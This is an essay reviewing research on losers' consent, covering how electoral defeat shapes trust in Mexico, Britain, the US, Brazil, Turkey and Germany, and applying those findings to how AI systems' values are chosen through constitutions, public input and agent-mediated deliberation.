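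Mongrain describes an earlier study of the 2016 Brexit referendum. Before the vote, people on both sides judged its fairness differently depending on whether they expected to win. Afterwards, their earlier expectations no longer made a significant difference to how fair they thought it had been.

That fits premise 3, but distrust could instead lead people to expect defeat. Suppose a voter believes there is a 30 per cent chance that fraud will defeat her side, and that her side would have an even chance in an honest vote. She then gives it only a 35 per cent chance of winning. A researcher who asks about both trust and expected results will find that expecting to lose goes with distrust, even though the distrust came first.

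### Two losing parties in Mexico

Mexico's 2012 presidential election had two important losing candidates, so researchers can compare parties that both had poor prospects. Enrique Peña Nieto of the Institutional Revolutionary Party (PRI) led for much of the campaign and won with 38.2 per cent. Andrés Manuel López Obrador, on the left, got 31.6 per cent. Josefina Vázquez Mota, whose National Action Party had held the presidency since 2000, got 25.4 per cent.

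*Partisan losers' effects* (Cantú and García-Ponce, 2015) draws on surveys taken two weeks before the vote and a month after it, and on an exit poll of more than 7,000 voters. Before the election, López Obrador's supporters were already 4 percentage points less likely than similar voters to expect it to be "very clean". As they left the polling station, they were 16 points less likely to be very confident that officials would count their vote. Vázquez Mota's supporters showed no such distrust at either stage, but after her defeat they were 12 points less likely than others to call the election very clean.

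Poor prospects alone do not explain distrust, because Vázquez Mota's supporters were not suspicious from the start. They were reassured by having their own party in office. López Obrador's supporters had reasons for doubt that did not depend on the polls. The left had suffered electoral manipulation and repression in earlier decades, he had lost the 2006 election by 0.56 percentage points, and he warned of fraud repeatedly in the last weeks of the campaign. Cantú and García-Ponce can't say how much each of these contributed.

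The change among Vázquez Mota's supporters is harder to blame on their leaders, because she and her party accepted the result. But the researchers interviewed different people each time, and the share who named her as their candidate dropped from 19 per cent before the vote to 8 per cent afterwards. The 80 or so people who still admitted supporting her may have been her most committed and bitter voters. It is also possible that many of her supporters had expected her to win.

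Later, a Mexican president attacked the institutions that run elections. *Happy winners, sore partisans?* found that voters for the president's party were more satisfied with democracy than the losers were, but trusted elections less. A leader's warnings can apparently lower supporters' trust in elections by more than being in power raises it.

### How an honest voter can come to suspect fraud

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in light of evidence, shows how a surprising result could lower trust even without bitterness about losing.

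Suppose a voter gives decisive fraud against her side a 2 per cent chance. She believes that such fraud would make defeat certain, and that her side would win an honest election with a probability of 90 per cent. Imagine 1,000 elections like this one. Fraud decides 20 of them, and her side loses all 20. It also loses 98 of the 980 honest elections. That makes 118 defeats, 20 of them fraudulent, so after a defeat she should put the chance of fraud at 20 in 118, or about 17 per cent:

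chance of fraud after defeat = 0.02 ÷ (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.10) ≈ 0.17

If she had expected an even contest, her side would have lost 490 of the honest elections, and the chance of fraud after a defeat would be 20 in 510, or about 4 per cent. A supporter of the other party might agree that there was a 2 per cent chance of fraud against her side, but expect it to lose an honest vote nine times in ten. After her side's defeat, he would put the chance of fraud at just over 2 per cent. With her original expectations, the loser is about eight times as suspicious as the winner, although they disagreed only about how popular the parties were.

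If the contest was even, her forecast was wrong, but she reasoned correctly from it. Such forecasting errors are common because people tend to expect their own side to win, even when the polls are against it. The example also shows why trust after a vote is a poor guide to trust before it. Before the result, she puts the chance of fraud at 2 per cent whichever forecast she makes.

Trump's claim in 2020 that he would win easily makes an honest defeat seem unlikely, while his claim that his opponents would cheat raises the starting estimate of fraud from 2 per cent. If a supporter starts out thinking there is a 30 per cent chance of fraud and still expects him to win nine honest elections in ten, his defeat raises her estimate to 81 per cent.

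*A belief systems analysis of fraud beliefs following the 2020 US election* describes a survey of 1,642 Americans, conducted while officials were still counting the votes. The researchers asked how strongly people would believe in fraud under different hypothetical results. Belief in fraud rose if their candidate lost and fell if he won, and it changed more among people with stronger preferences. *Debunking False Beliefs Requires Tackling Belief Systems* (Olson, 2023) reports that about a third of the sample attributed a hypothetical defeat almost entirely to fraud.

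### Telling inference from wishful thinking

A reaction that grows with partisanship may reflect *motivated reasoning*, in which people believe what they would like to be true, but strong partisans may also be surer of victory and quicker to suspect their opponents of cheating. *A Belief Systems Analysis of Fraud Beliefs Following the 2020 U.S. Election* (Botvinik-Nezer, Jones and Wager, 2022), a conference abstract on the same research, suggests that rational inference from biased starting beliefs may account for the apparent bias. To separate the explanations, researchers would have to compare people who made the same forecast and thought fraud equally likely, but cared about the result to different degrees. If inference alone explains the reaction, these people should react alike.

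Someone who gave her side a one-in-ten chance and then sees it win should, by the same arithmetic, wonder whether her side cheated, whereas wishful thinking predicts no such suspicion. Mongrain found that surprised winners trusted the count less than other winners, which supports honest inference. In 2020 this held after he adjusted for their earlier trust and political knowledge. They may still have been reacting to months of fraud claims, and "don't know" answers combine people who expected to lose with people who had no expectation.

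A voter's refusal to accept new evidence doesn't reliably show that she is biased, because she may distrust its source. If an audit that would detect nine in ten decisive frauds finds none, 2 of the 20 fraudulent defeats in the example would remain undetected, alongside the 98 honest ones. The voter's estimate of the probability of fraud should then fall from 17 per cent back to 2 per cent. But if she thinks the auditors are part of the plot, their report gives her no reason to change her estimate, and it stays at 17 per cent. *Noise, Fake News, and Tenacious Bayesians* makes this argument about Americans who still believed that the 2020 election was rigged after courts had thrown out the lawsuits.

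This defence, that people are reasoning from their earlier beliefs, can excuse almost any conclusion unless researchers check those earlier beliefs too. They could ask people how much they trust the auditors before the audit is published. If people who dislike the findings then decide that the auditors were corrupt, while people who like them do not, inference from earlier beliefs is no longer a good explanation. People's forecasts of who will win may also be wishful. *The Heart Trumps the Head* studies this in the 2016 campaign by measuring how much people changed their forecast of the winner after seeing new evidence. If people give more weight to welcome polls than to unwelcome ones, some of the bias arises before anyone votes.

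### Why uncertainty makes agreement easier

The earlier rating example shows what premise 3 would mean for an agreement. Take its discouraging case, in which good design adds only 1 point to a starting rating of 3, winning adds 3, and people withdraw their consent below 5. If they count the points for winning in proportion to their chance of winning, *p*, their rating beforehand is:

rating before the decision = 3 + 1 + 3*p*

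With an even chance of winning, both sides rate the procedure 5.5 and can agree to it. A group refuses only if it puts its chances below one in three. So evenly matched groups can agree even if premise 3 is true, although the losers' rating will drop to 4 once they know the result.

Uncertainty can also improve the procedure a group chooses, because a group that doesn't know whether it will be in the majority has a reason to want safeguards for the minority. Nexos' *Partisan effects in the perceptions of electoral integrity*, which draws on Przeworski's work, treats uncertainty about the winner as essential to democracy. It adds that people must accept that any contestant can win, trust the result and be sure of another chance to compete.

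Overconfidence helps two sides agree to a procedure but makes the agreement harder to keep. If each side thinks it has a 70 per cent chance, both rate the procedure 6.1 and sign willingly. One of them will then lose unexpectedly, which can make an honest person suspicious, as in the Bayesian example. An accurate forecast would lessen the shock, but it might also prevent the agreement, because a group that learned its true chance was 25 per cent would rate the procedure 4.75 and refuse to sign.

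Uncertainty may also disappear without a published forecast if the groups use the same procedure repeatedly and learn who tends to win. A minority that accepted majority voting when it hoped to win half the time may want to renegotiate after five defeats.

Some people's acceptance of an election result is conditional from the start. *The 2020 presidential election and beliefs about fraud* examined American surveys from 2012 to 2020 in which people said, before the vote, whether they would believe fraud was involved if their side lost. Such beliefs were common and stable, and only occasionally related to party. They existed well before Trump's defeat. A pollster who asked only about overall confidence could miss them among people who expected to win.

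People may also refuse an agreement because they doubt their opponents would keep it. In the October 2026 poll, 94 per cent of Democrats were not confident that Trump would accept a Republican defeat, and 63 per cent of Republicans were not confident that Democratic leaders would accept a Democratic defeat.

Information about the procedure seems to reduce distrust before a vote. In a June 2022 poll reported in The Hill's *Most voters confident midterms will be conducted fairly and reliably*, only 3 in 10 Republicans were confident of fair elections free from fraud. Their confidence rose by 21 points after they read about existing safeguards, and it also rose among Democrats and independents. These voters had not yet faced a loss, and as with the information campaigns that researchers tested after that year's midterms, the increase might not have lasted after a defeat.

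## Whether distrustful losers still accept the result

Two years after the 2020 election, 55 per cent of Republicans still doubted that Joe Biden had won it fairly or were unsure (Carey, Fogarty and colleagues, 2025, *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*). Yet in Biden's almost two years in office, there had been no general refusal to pay taxes or obey federal law.

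According to Premise 4, people who judge a procedure unfair withdraw their consent. Whether this is true depends on what counts as withdrawing consent. A voter whose candidate for governor has just lost may be dissatisfied with how democracy works in her state, think that officials miscounted the votes, or deny that the winner has any right to govern. She can hold any of these attitudes without acting against the result, for example by defying the new governor's laws or joining a crowd that tries to stop the inauguration. Most surveys of losers measure satisfaction or perceived fairness, whereas consent concerns the winner's right to govern and what people do about it.

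### Democratic norms in 35 elections

Tomic and colleagues examined whether winners and losers differ as much in their commitment to democratic norms as in their satisfaction with democracy. They used surveys from 35 national elections in 30 countries between 2016 and 2021. Respondents rated, from 1 to 5, their satisfaction with democracy and their agreement with two statements. The first was that what most people want should always win out, even when it conflicts with minority rights. The second was that a strong leader is good even if the leader "bends the rules to get things done".

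Winners were 0.33 points more satisfied than losers. Adjusting for the size of the party each person voted for reduced the gap to 0.19, since supporters of large parties tend to be more satisfied whether or not they win.

With the same adjustment, winners also agreed more than losers with both statements about norms, but only by about 0.06 points, or 1.5 per cent of the scale's range. Without the adjustment, the gaps were still only about a third as large as the gap in satisfaction.

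Affective polarization widened the gap between winners and losers in satisfaction, but not in commitment to norms. Among the least polarized voters, winners and losers were about equally satisfied. Among the most polarized, the gap reached about half a point, mostly because losers were less satisfied. This went against the theory of Tomic and colleagues, who had expected hostility between parties to weaken commitment to norms as well. They also considered whether people were hiding undemocratic opinions from interviewers. In five countries, some respondents answered privately online, and their answers were not consistently less democratic than those given to an interviewer.

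Winners and losers can give similar answers without either side being firmly committed. The average answer was 2.98 on majority rule and 2.82 on leaders who bend the rules, both close to the midpoint of 3. A small change in the average can also come from a large change among a few people. If 97 per cent of winners kept the same opinion and 3 per cent moved two points towards favouring a leader who bends the rules, the winners' average would rise by 0.06. In a country where 20 million people voted for the winner, that 3 per cent would be 600,000 people.

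### Two surveys that a result interrupted

To isolate the effect of winning and losing, Tomic and colleagues also studied two surveys that were under way when people learned who would govern. In New Zealand's 2017 election, the governing National Party came first, and most people expected it to form a coalition with a smaller party, New Zealand First. On 19 October, New Zealand First chose Labour instead. Interviewers questioned 1,019 people before the announcement and 789 after it.

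Before the announcement, National and Labour voters were almost equally satisfied with democracy, at 3.54 and 3.56 out of 5. Afterwards, satisfaction fell by 0.30 points among National voters, a quarter of a standard deviation, and did not change among Labour voters. The study of coalition announcements in Norway, the Netherlands and Iceland found no such fall among losers, but it probably could not have detected one of this size.

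National voters did not change their views on either norm, but Labour voters became more favourable to a strong leader who bends the rules, by about a fifth of a standard deviation. This was the only significant change in four tests of norms, so it could be chance, but it is consistent with people caring less about limits on power once their own side holds it.

After Gabriel Boric defeated José Antonio Kast in Chile's presidential run-off of December 2021, trust in the government rose by 0.63 points on a scale from 0 to 10 among Boric's voters and did not change detectably among Kast's. Neither side's survey answers changed significantly on how important majority rule and minority rights are to democracy, or on whether it would be good for a strong leader to govern without the National Assembly. This was true even among the most polarized voters.

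The Chilean comparison is odd because Boric did not take office until March 2022. His voters may have been thinking of the incoming government, or become more content with politics in general. Kast's voters had also trusted the outgoing government more to begin with, so Boric's victory narrowed the gap in trust.

### Whether these questions measure consent

Losers' consent consists of accepting the result, recognising the winners' right to govern and obeying their laws, and neither of the two statements about norms mentions any of these. A loser who disagrees that the majority should prevail over minority rights may only want the courts to protect her, and may obey every law the winners pass. Another loser may agree with the statement but reject the result, because he believes that his own side is the real majority and the count was false.

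The statement about strong leaders is an even weaker measure of losers' consent. Tomic and colleagues intend it mainly to measure winners' restraint, which it does reasonably well. Their study is therefore better evidence that winning does not turn most people against limits on power than that losers will accept defeat.

In March 2024, Blais, Bol and Plescia (2026, *What Electoral Outcomes Foster Electoral Consent and Dissent?*) asked each of 5,370 German adults to rate the acceptability of five imaginary election results from 0 to 10. Each result showed every party's seats in parliament and cabinet and the chancellor's party, and was randomly generated within plausible limits. Respondents who rated a result below 5 also rated how likely they were to join a protest contesting it.

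Respondents rated 55 per cent of the results below the midpoint and gave 29 per cent a zero. They leaned towards protesting against 23 per cent of all the results, or about four in ten of those they had rated unacceptable. So even in an imaginary election, many people who reject a result do not expect to protest. Among the low ratings, lower scores were only weakly associated with greater willingness to protest (a correlation of −0.26).

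Which parties governed affected acceptance much more than features such as whether the largest party was in government. Acceptance rose by 0.7 points when a respondent's favourite party went from no cabinet seats to half of them, and fell by 2.2 points when the party they disliked most did so. Supporters of the Greens rated results at 5.5 on average if the Alternative for Germany (AfD) was out of government and 2.5 if it was in. AfD supporters minded the Greens much less, rating results at 5.0 with the Greens out of government and 4.4 with them in. Across all the results, AfD supporters were the most accepting group, although Schäfer and Wenker had found that defeat lowered populist voters' satisfaction more than that of others. AfD supporters' high acceptance may be because the computer often put their party in government, but voters can also be dissatisfied without refusing to accept a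 result.

These figures probably exaggerate how many Germans would refuse consent after a real election. The computer could put parties with little in common into the same coalition. The word "acceptable" is also ambiguous, since a person may find a government unacceptable and still recognise its right to govern. Most protests are lawful, and Blais and colleagues acknowledge that some people would protest because they believed the new government was a danger to democracy.

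The German experiment also bears on premise 4, because people rejected many of the imaginary election results even though none of the elections contained any sign of fraud or unfairness. As in the Swedish experiments on procedures, losers can withhold consent without thinking the procedure unfair.

After the 2016 Brexit referendum, researchers asked losing voters whether they accepted the result. In an article for LSE, they distinguish "sore" losers, who refused to recognise the result as legitimate, from "graceful" ones, who accepted that the vote had followed the proper rules. Tilley and Hobolt argue in *Losers' consent and emotions in the aftermath of the Brexit referendum* that anger makes losers less willing to accept a result. In American experiments by Lawall and colleagues, however, prompting anger about a defeat did not change people's support for political violence or democratic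 norms. Both could be true if anger makes a vote seem less fair without changing what people are prepared to do about it.

### Winners who excuse a breach of the rules

Winners can also break a procedural agreement by using their victory to change the rules. In 2017 Turkey held a referendum on abolishing the office of prime minister and weakening the checks on the president. President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan and his party campaigned for the change, and the main opposition parties against it. In 2018, a week before the first presidential election under the new system, Şaşmaz, Yagci and Ziblatt gave voters differing information about Erdoğan's chances of re-election (*How Voters Respond to Presidential Assaults on Checks and Balances*, 2022).

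At least 10 per cent of voters changed their opinion of the new system according to who seemed likely to win. Some opposition voters who had rejected a powerful presidency began to support it once they learned that their own candidate might hold it. Such changes were more common among people who felt more distant from the other side or who worried about how the economy would fare after Erdoğan. The researchers consider the information they gave voters to be a weak prompt, so the true share with such flexible views may be higher.

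The Turkish experiment helps to interpret the small gaps in the 35 elections. Tomic and colleagues suggest that people may be more principled than researchers expected, or shrewd enough to want limits on power because their own side will lose one day. The second explanation resembles Przeworski's model and works only while the next election is uncertain. If a leader seems invincible, his supporters no longer have this reason to want limits. Some Turkish voters apparently did reason this way, since they cared less about limits on the president when they expected the president to be theirs.

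Research in Nigeria and Britain, which Tomic and colleagues review, also suggests that winners are more willing than losers to let a government gain power over other institutions or break procedural rules. *Threats of Electoral Violence and Support for Democracy in Nigeria*, the abstract of a talk on the Nigerian research, suggests that election violence may contribute to this by making people want to protect their own group. The government's supporters may then favour a stronger executive while the opposition's supporters resist it. For Britain, Bertsou, Marien and Werner, in *Whatever it Takes?*, give the example of Boris Johnson's decision to prorogue, or suspend, parliament during the 2019 dispute over Brexit. Brexit supporters had to weigh a dubious procedure against a result they liked.

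That choice is harder than the one Tomic and colleagues gave their respondents. A winner loses little by disagreeing with a general statement about leaders who bend the rules, but she may lose the policy she voted for if she objects when her own leader bends a rule. This difference probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Tomic and colleagues want future research to combine questions about norms with choices between candidates.

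However, something other than winning may lead people to tolerate such breaches. Tomic and colleagues cite a study of seven European countries in which supporters of populist, radical or nationalist right-wing parties were the least likely to punish their own party for undermining democracy, whether or not that party had ever governed. Some people who excuse a government's abuses may therefore have held the same views when their party was in opposition.

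### Washington and Brasília

Carey and colleagues cite figures showing that confidence in the national vote count fell from 56 to 28 per cent among Donald Trump's supporters after the 2020 election. On 6 January 2021, a crowd that believed his claims of fraud broke into the Capitol while Congress was certifying Biden's victory. If the survey was representative, roughly 50 million of Trump's approximately 74 million voters lacked confidence in the count, but only about 2,000 people entered the building.

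Many others protested lawfully in Washington that day, and some people who stayed at home no doubt sympathised with the attack. But distrust of the count was far from enough to make the typical loser act against the result. The 2,000 who did stopped the certification for several hours. Vice President Mike Pence refused Trump's demand that he reject electoral votes, and Congress finished the certification that night, although more than a hundred House Republicans voted to reject the results from at least one state. The transfer of power depended far more on Pence and Congress than on the average opinion of Trump's voters.

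In Brazil, President Jair Bolsonaro trailed Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva in the polls in 2022 and repeatedly claimed, without evidence, that the electronic voting machines were insecure. Lula won the run-off on 30 October. Bolsonaro's supporters camped outside military bases and asked the army to intervene. On 8 January 2023, a week after Lula's inauguration, protesters from the camp at army headquarters in Brasília marched to the Congress building and ransacked it. The security forces soon restored order and arrested many of the protesters.

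The crowd in Washington had hoped to stop the handover of power, but the protesters in Brasília could not, because Lula had already taken office. They needed the army to take power, and it did not. In both countries a defeated president had given his supporters a reason to resist, and the attempt failed because people who held office or commanded troops did not join it. An agreement on a procedure might similarly survive millions of resentful losers but fail if a few people in key positions stop following it.

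### The American midterms of 2026

By contrast, high-profile losing candidates conceded in November 2026. On election night, as it became clear that Democrats would retake both chambers of Congress, Trump told Fox News that he would accept the results, asking, "Why wouldn't I?" But a few days later he posted, "Does anybody really believe that this 'Election' was honest". Texas Public Radio reports that most candidates for offices overseeing state elections who had denied earlier results lost their races, so fewer officials will be able to act on such claims.

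Fifty-two per cent of Republican voters trusted that officials had counted the votes accurately, but only 15 per cent said that politicians were talking too much about voter fraud. Thad Kousser described this as continuing demand for fraud claims, which politicians were still supplying. His remark suggests that leaders follow their supporters as well as lead them. A candidate who concedes may disappoint voters who want to hear that the election was stolen, which gives even a politician who knows that he lost a reason not to concede.

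The midterms are a milder test of losers' consent than the elections of 2020 in the United States and 2022 in Brazil. Trump lost his majorities in Congress but kept the presidency, so he had less reason to resist. His supporters also had less to fear from the winners, since he could still veto their laws. The new Congress had not yet met when the poll of Republican voters came out on 20 November.

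### What makes losers more willing to accept a result

Carey and colleagues ran experiments in the United States and Brazil after Trump's and Bolsonaro's claims of election fraud. Just before the 2022 midterms, they randomly divided Americans into three groups. The first read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Trump's claims. The second read a warning that they might encounter false claims, followed by facts from the federal cybersecurity agency about how officials protect elections. This is *prebunking*, giving people accurate information before a false claim reaches them. The third read something unrelated to politics. In February 2023 the researchers repeated the experiment in Brazil with statements mostly from Bolsonaro's allies and facts from the country's electoral court.

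| Who answered | Belief | Unrelated text | Own side's figures | Warning and facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Americans | Biden was the rightful winner in 2020 | 71.8% | 76.1% | 75.4% |
| Republicans | Biden was the rightful winner in 2020 | 32.5% | 43.8% | 38.5% |
| All Brazilians | Confident in the 2022 election | 56.6% | 64.2% | 63.4% |
| The third of Brazilians warmest towards Bolsonaro | Confident in the 2022 election | 20.0% | 28.5% | 28.2% |

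Reading that judges and officials from their own party had rejected the fraud claims raised Republicans' acceptance of Biden's victory by 11 points, nearly twice as much as the warning and facts did. This is the most encouraging figure in the study because it shows more of the losing side accepting the winner's right to office. But even right after reading this, most Republicans still did not accept that Biden had won. None of the American messages was a concession by Trump, which might have had a much larger effect.

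In Brazil, the facts had broader effects than the endorsements. The facts also reduced belief in specific false claims and lowered estimates of how common fraud was. This may be because facts about safeguards apply to every election, while an ally's endorsement concerns only one.

It is unclear how long either effect lasts. When Carey and colleagues questioned the Americans again in December 2022 and January 2023, they could no longer detect most effects of hearing from Republican figures. In December, the warning and facts still reduced belief that fraud had been common in 2020. But the later estimates did not differ measurably from the first ones, and only 54 per cent of the participants were still answering by January. The effects may have faded, or the sample may have become too small to detect them.

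A further American experiment in January 2023 tested whether the warning was necessary by giving some people the facts with the warning and others the facts alone. Among Republicans, belief in false claims about elections fell from 41 per cent to 24 per cent with the warning and 20 per cent without it. The warning therefore did not help, and it may have weakened the message for some Republicans. Carey and colleagues suggest that it reminded them of fact-checkers, whom most Republicans regard as biased. The facts were simple. According to Scientific American, they included that officials regularly update voter lists and that voting-machine software undergoes rigorous testing.

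But learning these facts did not make people much more confident in elections. About 87 per cent of participants were confident in the 2022 election whichever text they read, though on a finer scale the facts without the warning did raise confidence slightly. *Correcting U.S. Election Misinformation What Works* (2024), Democratic Erosion's review of the research for policymakers, similarly reports that corrections work best against the false claim they address and less well on people's general faith in elections. A voter can learn that dead people did not vote in her state and still suspect another kind of cheating.

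Explanations may work better when they prepare people for something that will really happen. Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues (2024) found in *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust* that slow counts make voters suspicious, but that telling people about the delay in advance offset the loss of trust. In terms of the earlier Bayesian example, a delay looks like evidence of fraud unless officials predicted it.

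Audits did not settle the disputes over the 2020 US election or the 2022 Brazilian election. After the Arizona audit, most Republicans still believed that fraud had decided the result. In Brazil, the Defence Ministry examined the election and found no support for Bolsonaro's claims. His supporters might have been expected to trust the ministry, since they were appealing to the armed forces at the time, but they still set up their camps. Neither case had a comparison group, so the audits' effect on distrust is unknown.

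Most of this research measures beliefs about elections, which are only part of consent. *How to be Gracious about Political Loss* describes three experiments with 4,700 Norwegians and Swedes on policy disputes between elections. People on the losing side judged the process more favourably when politicians were good losers. The appendix reports how willing losers in the first experiment were to accept the decision and comply with it. Those who received no message averaged 4.31 for acceptance and 4.46 for compliance. Scores were 0.13 and 0.06 points higher with a good-loser message, differences that could easily be due to chance. The margins of error, a little under half a point either way, leave room for a modest benefit. But a gracious politician may improve losers' opinion of a procedure more than their willingness to comply with its result.

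## Whether the same pattern would undo agreement on how to choose an AI system's values

In the evidence so far, the losers had lost an election, a court case or a dispute over public policy. Premise 5 assumes that losing an argument about an AI system's values would be much the same. Direct evidence is scarce because companies have mostly chosen the values themselves, without a vote.

### Who chooses, and who can lose

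After a language model has learned to predict text, its developer trains it further to shape its behavior. In one common method, paid raters compare pairs of answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) notes that this method resolves disagreements between raters only implicitly. If raters disagree about assisted dying, for example, the training determines how the model responds on the topic without anyone announcing a decision, and users on the losing side may never learn that there was a choice.

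*Constitutional AI*, the method behind Anthropic's Claude models, makes the choice of values easier to see. Developers write the principles in a document called a constitution. The model revises its answers to fit the document and learns from the revisions. In a later round of training, an AI system judges answers against the same principles. *Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) supports the method because people can read the document, cite it and argue with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) also argues that written principles make democratic debate about a model's values more feasible.

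Usually the company writes the document. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* suggests that in practice this may often mean a company board. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company first published in 2024. *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes it as a document that the company changes as it learns from use and feedback. Anyone outside the company can lose under this method, even a large majority of users.

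Companies have also asked the public what values an AI system should have. In Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI project of 2023, participants suggested principles and voted on them. A model trained on the results showed less social bias than one trained on standard principles, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of research. The losers were people whose suggestions got too few votes. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* objects that the process offered no formal guarantees, and recommends borrowing from the theory of elections with several winners. One method from that field, the Method of Equal Shares, gave a minority of voters its share of a city budget.

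For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI asked more than 1,000 people around the world how its models should behave. It found that they largely agreed with its Model Spec, and changed the document in response to some of the disagreements. A summary on Longterm Wiki says that OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposals, then adopted some, deferred others and set the rest aside for reasons of principle or feasibility. Participants were therefore advising the company, and someone in the majority could still lose. In March 2026, OpenAI said it was still investing in this kind of public feedback.

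Governments can restrict what companies choose. In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Premise 5 is most plausible under this method, because most people who lose the argument about AI values also lost the election.

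In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel proposed a way to have fewer losers, which is to look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can all accept rather than for the one true morality. They may already agree on some, such as basic human rights. They might also agree on principles if they had to choose without knowing their own place in society, much as groups find it easier to accept a procedure while the winner is uncertain. But broad principles do not settle every dispute. People who all accept respect for life and personal choice can still disagree about whether a chatbot should discourage assisted dying.

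Whatever the method, losers can also object to its design even if the vote itself was honest, as they can when a party has drawn the electoral map. Beltoft and colleagues point out that whoever designs a public procedure has already made choices about values, such as who takes part and how to resolve disagreement, and may have done so without authorisation from any earlier democratic procedure.

### What participants thought of three procedures

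People often agree on AI policy until they have to give something up. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) first had AI agents negotiate written policies on behalf of simulated members of the public. The simulated people were readily satisfied, and every discussion ended at the earliest possible round because the agents already agreed. Disagreement appeared when the researchers changed the task to dividing a fixed budget between four priorities, so that more money for one meant less for another. Real people may behave differently, but the result is a reason to be cautious about surveys in which the public largely agrees with a company's principles, since general wording can hide a conflict.

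In the main experiment, 746 Americans each divided AI safety budgets using three procedures. In one, they discussed the budget directly with four AI agents that played other members of the public. In another, an AI agent interviewed them and then argued on their behalf. In the third, a single AI system interviewed them and wrote the budget alone. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for direct discussion, 6.9 for representation by an agent and 6.1 for the single system.

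Participants also rated how fair and ethical each procedure was. They rated direct discussion 0.30 standard deviations above the single system and representation by an agent 0.25 above it. The difference between direct discussion and representation could be due to chance. So people prefer ways of choosing AI policy in which someone argues for their opinions.

These are averages over people who got more and less of what they wanted, so they can't show whether the losers thought a procedure fair. The participants also couldn't lose to other people, because the other members of the public were AI agents. And most people could get part of what they wanted, because the group was dividing a budget. If someone wants to split it 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent and the group settles on four equal shares, only 20 per cent of the money goes somewhere she did not want it, so the result is 80 per cent similar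 to her preference by the researchers' measure.

Anthis and colleagues used that measure in 5,947 further discussions, all between agents representing simulated people, to find out what gave an agent influence. The final budget was closer to a person's preference if that person's agent wrote longer messages, cooperated less, stated its preferences in numbers or spoke later. The company whose model the agent ran on also mattered. These advantages are unrelated to the merits of a person's opinion, so someone who lost because her agent was brief and cooperative would have a legitimate complaint about the procedure. One participant in the main experiment wrote, "I felt like my agent was steamrolled", and 80 per cent of participants were moderately or extremely worried that people could manipulate such a system.

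### Favourable results in decisions by AI systems

Psychologists have studied more directly how results affect perceived fairness when an AI system makes a decision. In *AI Resource Allocation* (Esch, Werner and colleagues, 2025), 929 German adults took part in four imaginary allocations of work tasks, working hours, garden plots and kindergarten places. Each participant entered their preferences and waited while a supposed AI system divided the options among them and 40 others. They got their preferred option in two of the four cases, chosen at random.

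The researchers also varied how much they explained about how the system decided. Some participants got no explanation, others read a short list of the factors it used, and a third group got a description of the algorithm, a diagram of a neural network and a table of everyone's preferences.

A favourable result was the strongest predictor of perceived fairness. It also raised trust, acceptance and willingness to use the system again. The explanations made no difference, even to people who got a bad result. The study reports its evidence as *Bayes factors*, which measure how much better the data fit a model with an effect than a model without one. For the effect of a favourable result on the perceived fairness of the process, the factor has 154 digits. That leaves no doubt that the effect exists, but it doesn't show its size. With 929 people judging four decisions each, even a moderate effect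 would produce an enormous factor.

This supports premise 1 in a new setting, but supports premise 2 less strongly. The experiment varied only the explanation, which is one part of designed fairness. All participants could state a preference, and none saw a system that was biased or ignored people's input. They also knew the decisions would not affect them.

Esch, Fares and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Based Decision Making*, studied real decisions about which presentation or project topics 329 students on 39 university courses would receive. The same simple algorithm matched students to topics on every course, but lecturers on some courses said that they would allocate the topics themselves, while lecturers on others said that an AI system would do it. On about half of the courses, the lecturers also told students that the process was fair.

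Neither statement affected how fair students thought the process was or how much they trusted it. The average fairness rating was about 3.8 out of 5 among students who had heard that the process was fair and 3.7 among those who had not. The data were about five times more likely if the assurance had no effect than if it had one. Ratings rose strongly with how favourable students thought their own topic was. This is only a correlation, because students rated both afterwards, and those who suspected the lecturer of favouritism might have liked their topics less for that reason.

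Calling a process fair does nothing, which isn't surprising, since the organiser of an unfair process would also call it fair. In the American experiments after 2020, specific facts about how officials protect elections reduced belief in false claims of fraud. The German participants in the 2025 study also got specific facts, but they probably had no suspicion to begin with that the facts could remove.

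Both German studies concern decisions an AI system makes about who gets what, whereas choosing an AI system's values is a decision about the system itself and affects everyone who uses it. A parent who doesn't get a kindergarten place loses something concrete, but someone who dislikes how a chatbot discusses assisted dying may rarely encounter the subject. So although the studies show that people judge technical procedures by their results too, they can't show how strongly people would react to losing a dispute about values.

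### An experiment in which everyone lost

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied losers' consent. They asked 181 people in the United States to vote on three proposals: using race and gender in hiring decisions to reduce inequality, raising the federal minimum wage to $30 an hour, and strongly prioritising domestic workers over foreign applicants. Every participant then learned that the decision had gone against their vote.

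The researchers randomly varied two things. About a week before voting, about half of the participants talked to an AI interviewer for 45 minutes about their lives and their views on work. About half also saw a chart of other people's views before they learned the result. The chart placed people by how strongly an AI model predicted they would support the proposal. Participants who saw it had to open the profiles of three people with different views, where they could read about those people's lives and hear recordings of them describing their experiences. Participants who didn't see the chart saw only the proposal and the decision.

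Seeing the chart and the profiles raised trust in the decision by 0.71 standard deviations, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 0.41 to 1.01. It also made people feel they understood how the group had reached the decision (0.77). Their support for the policies themselves did not change detectably. This is encouraging for procedural agreement, because losers' trust rose substantially even though they still disagreed with the result.

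The evidence on compliance is weaker. Willingness to abide by the decisions rose by 0.34 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.04 to 0.64. If the chart had no effect, a difference at least this large would arise about six times in 100 (p = .06). The smaller estimate fits the Swedish experiments on human decisions, in which procedures affected perceived fairness more than acceptance. But the two intervals overlap, so the real effects on trust and compliance could be similar.

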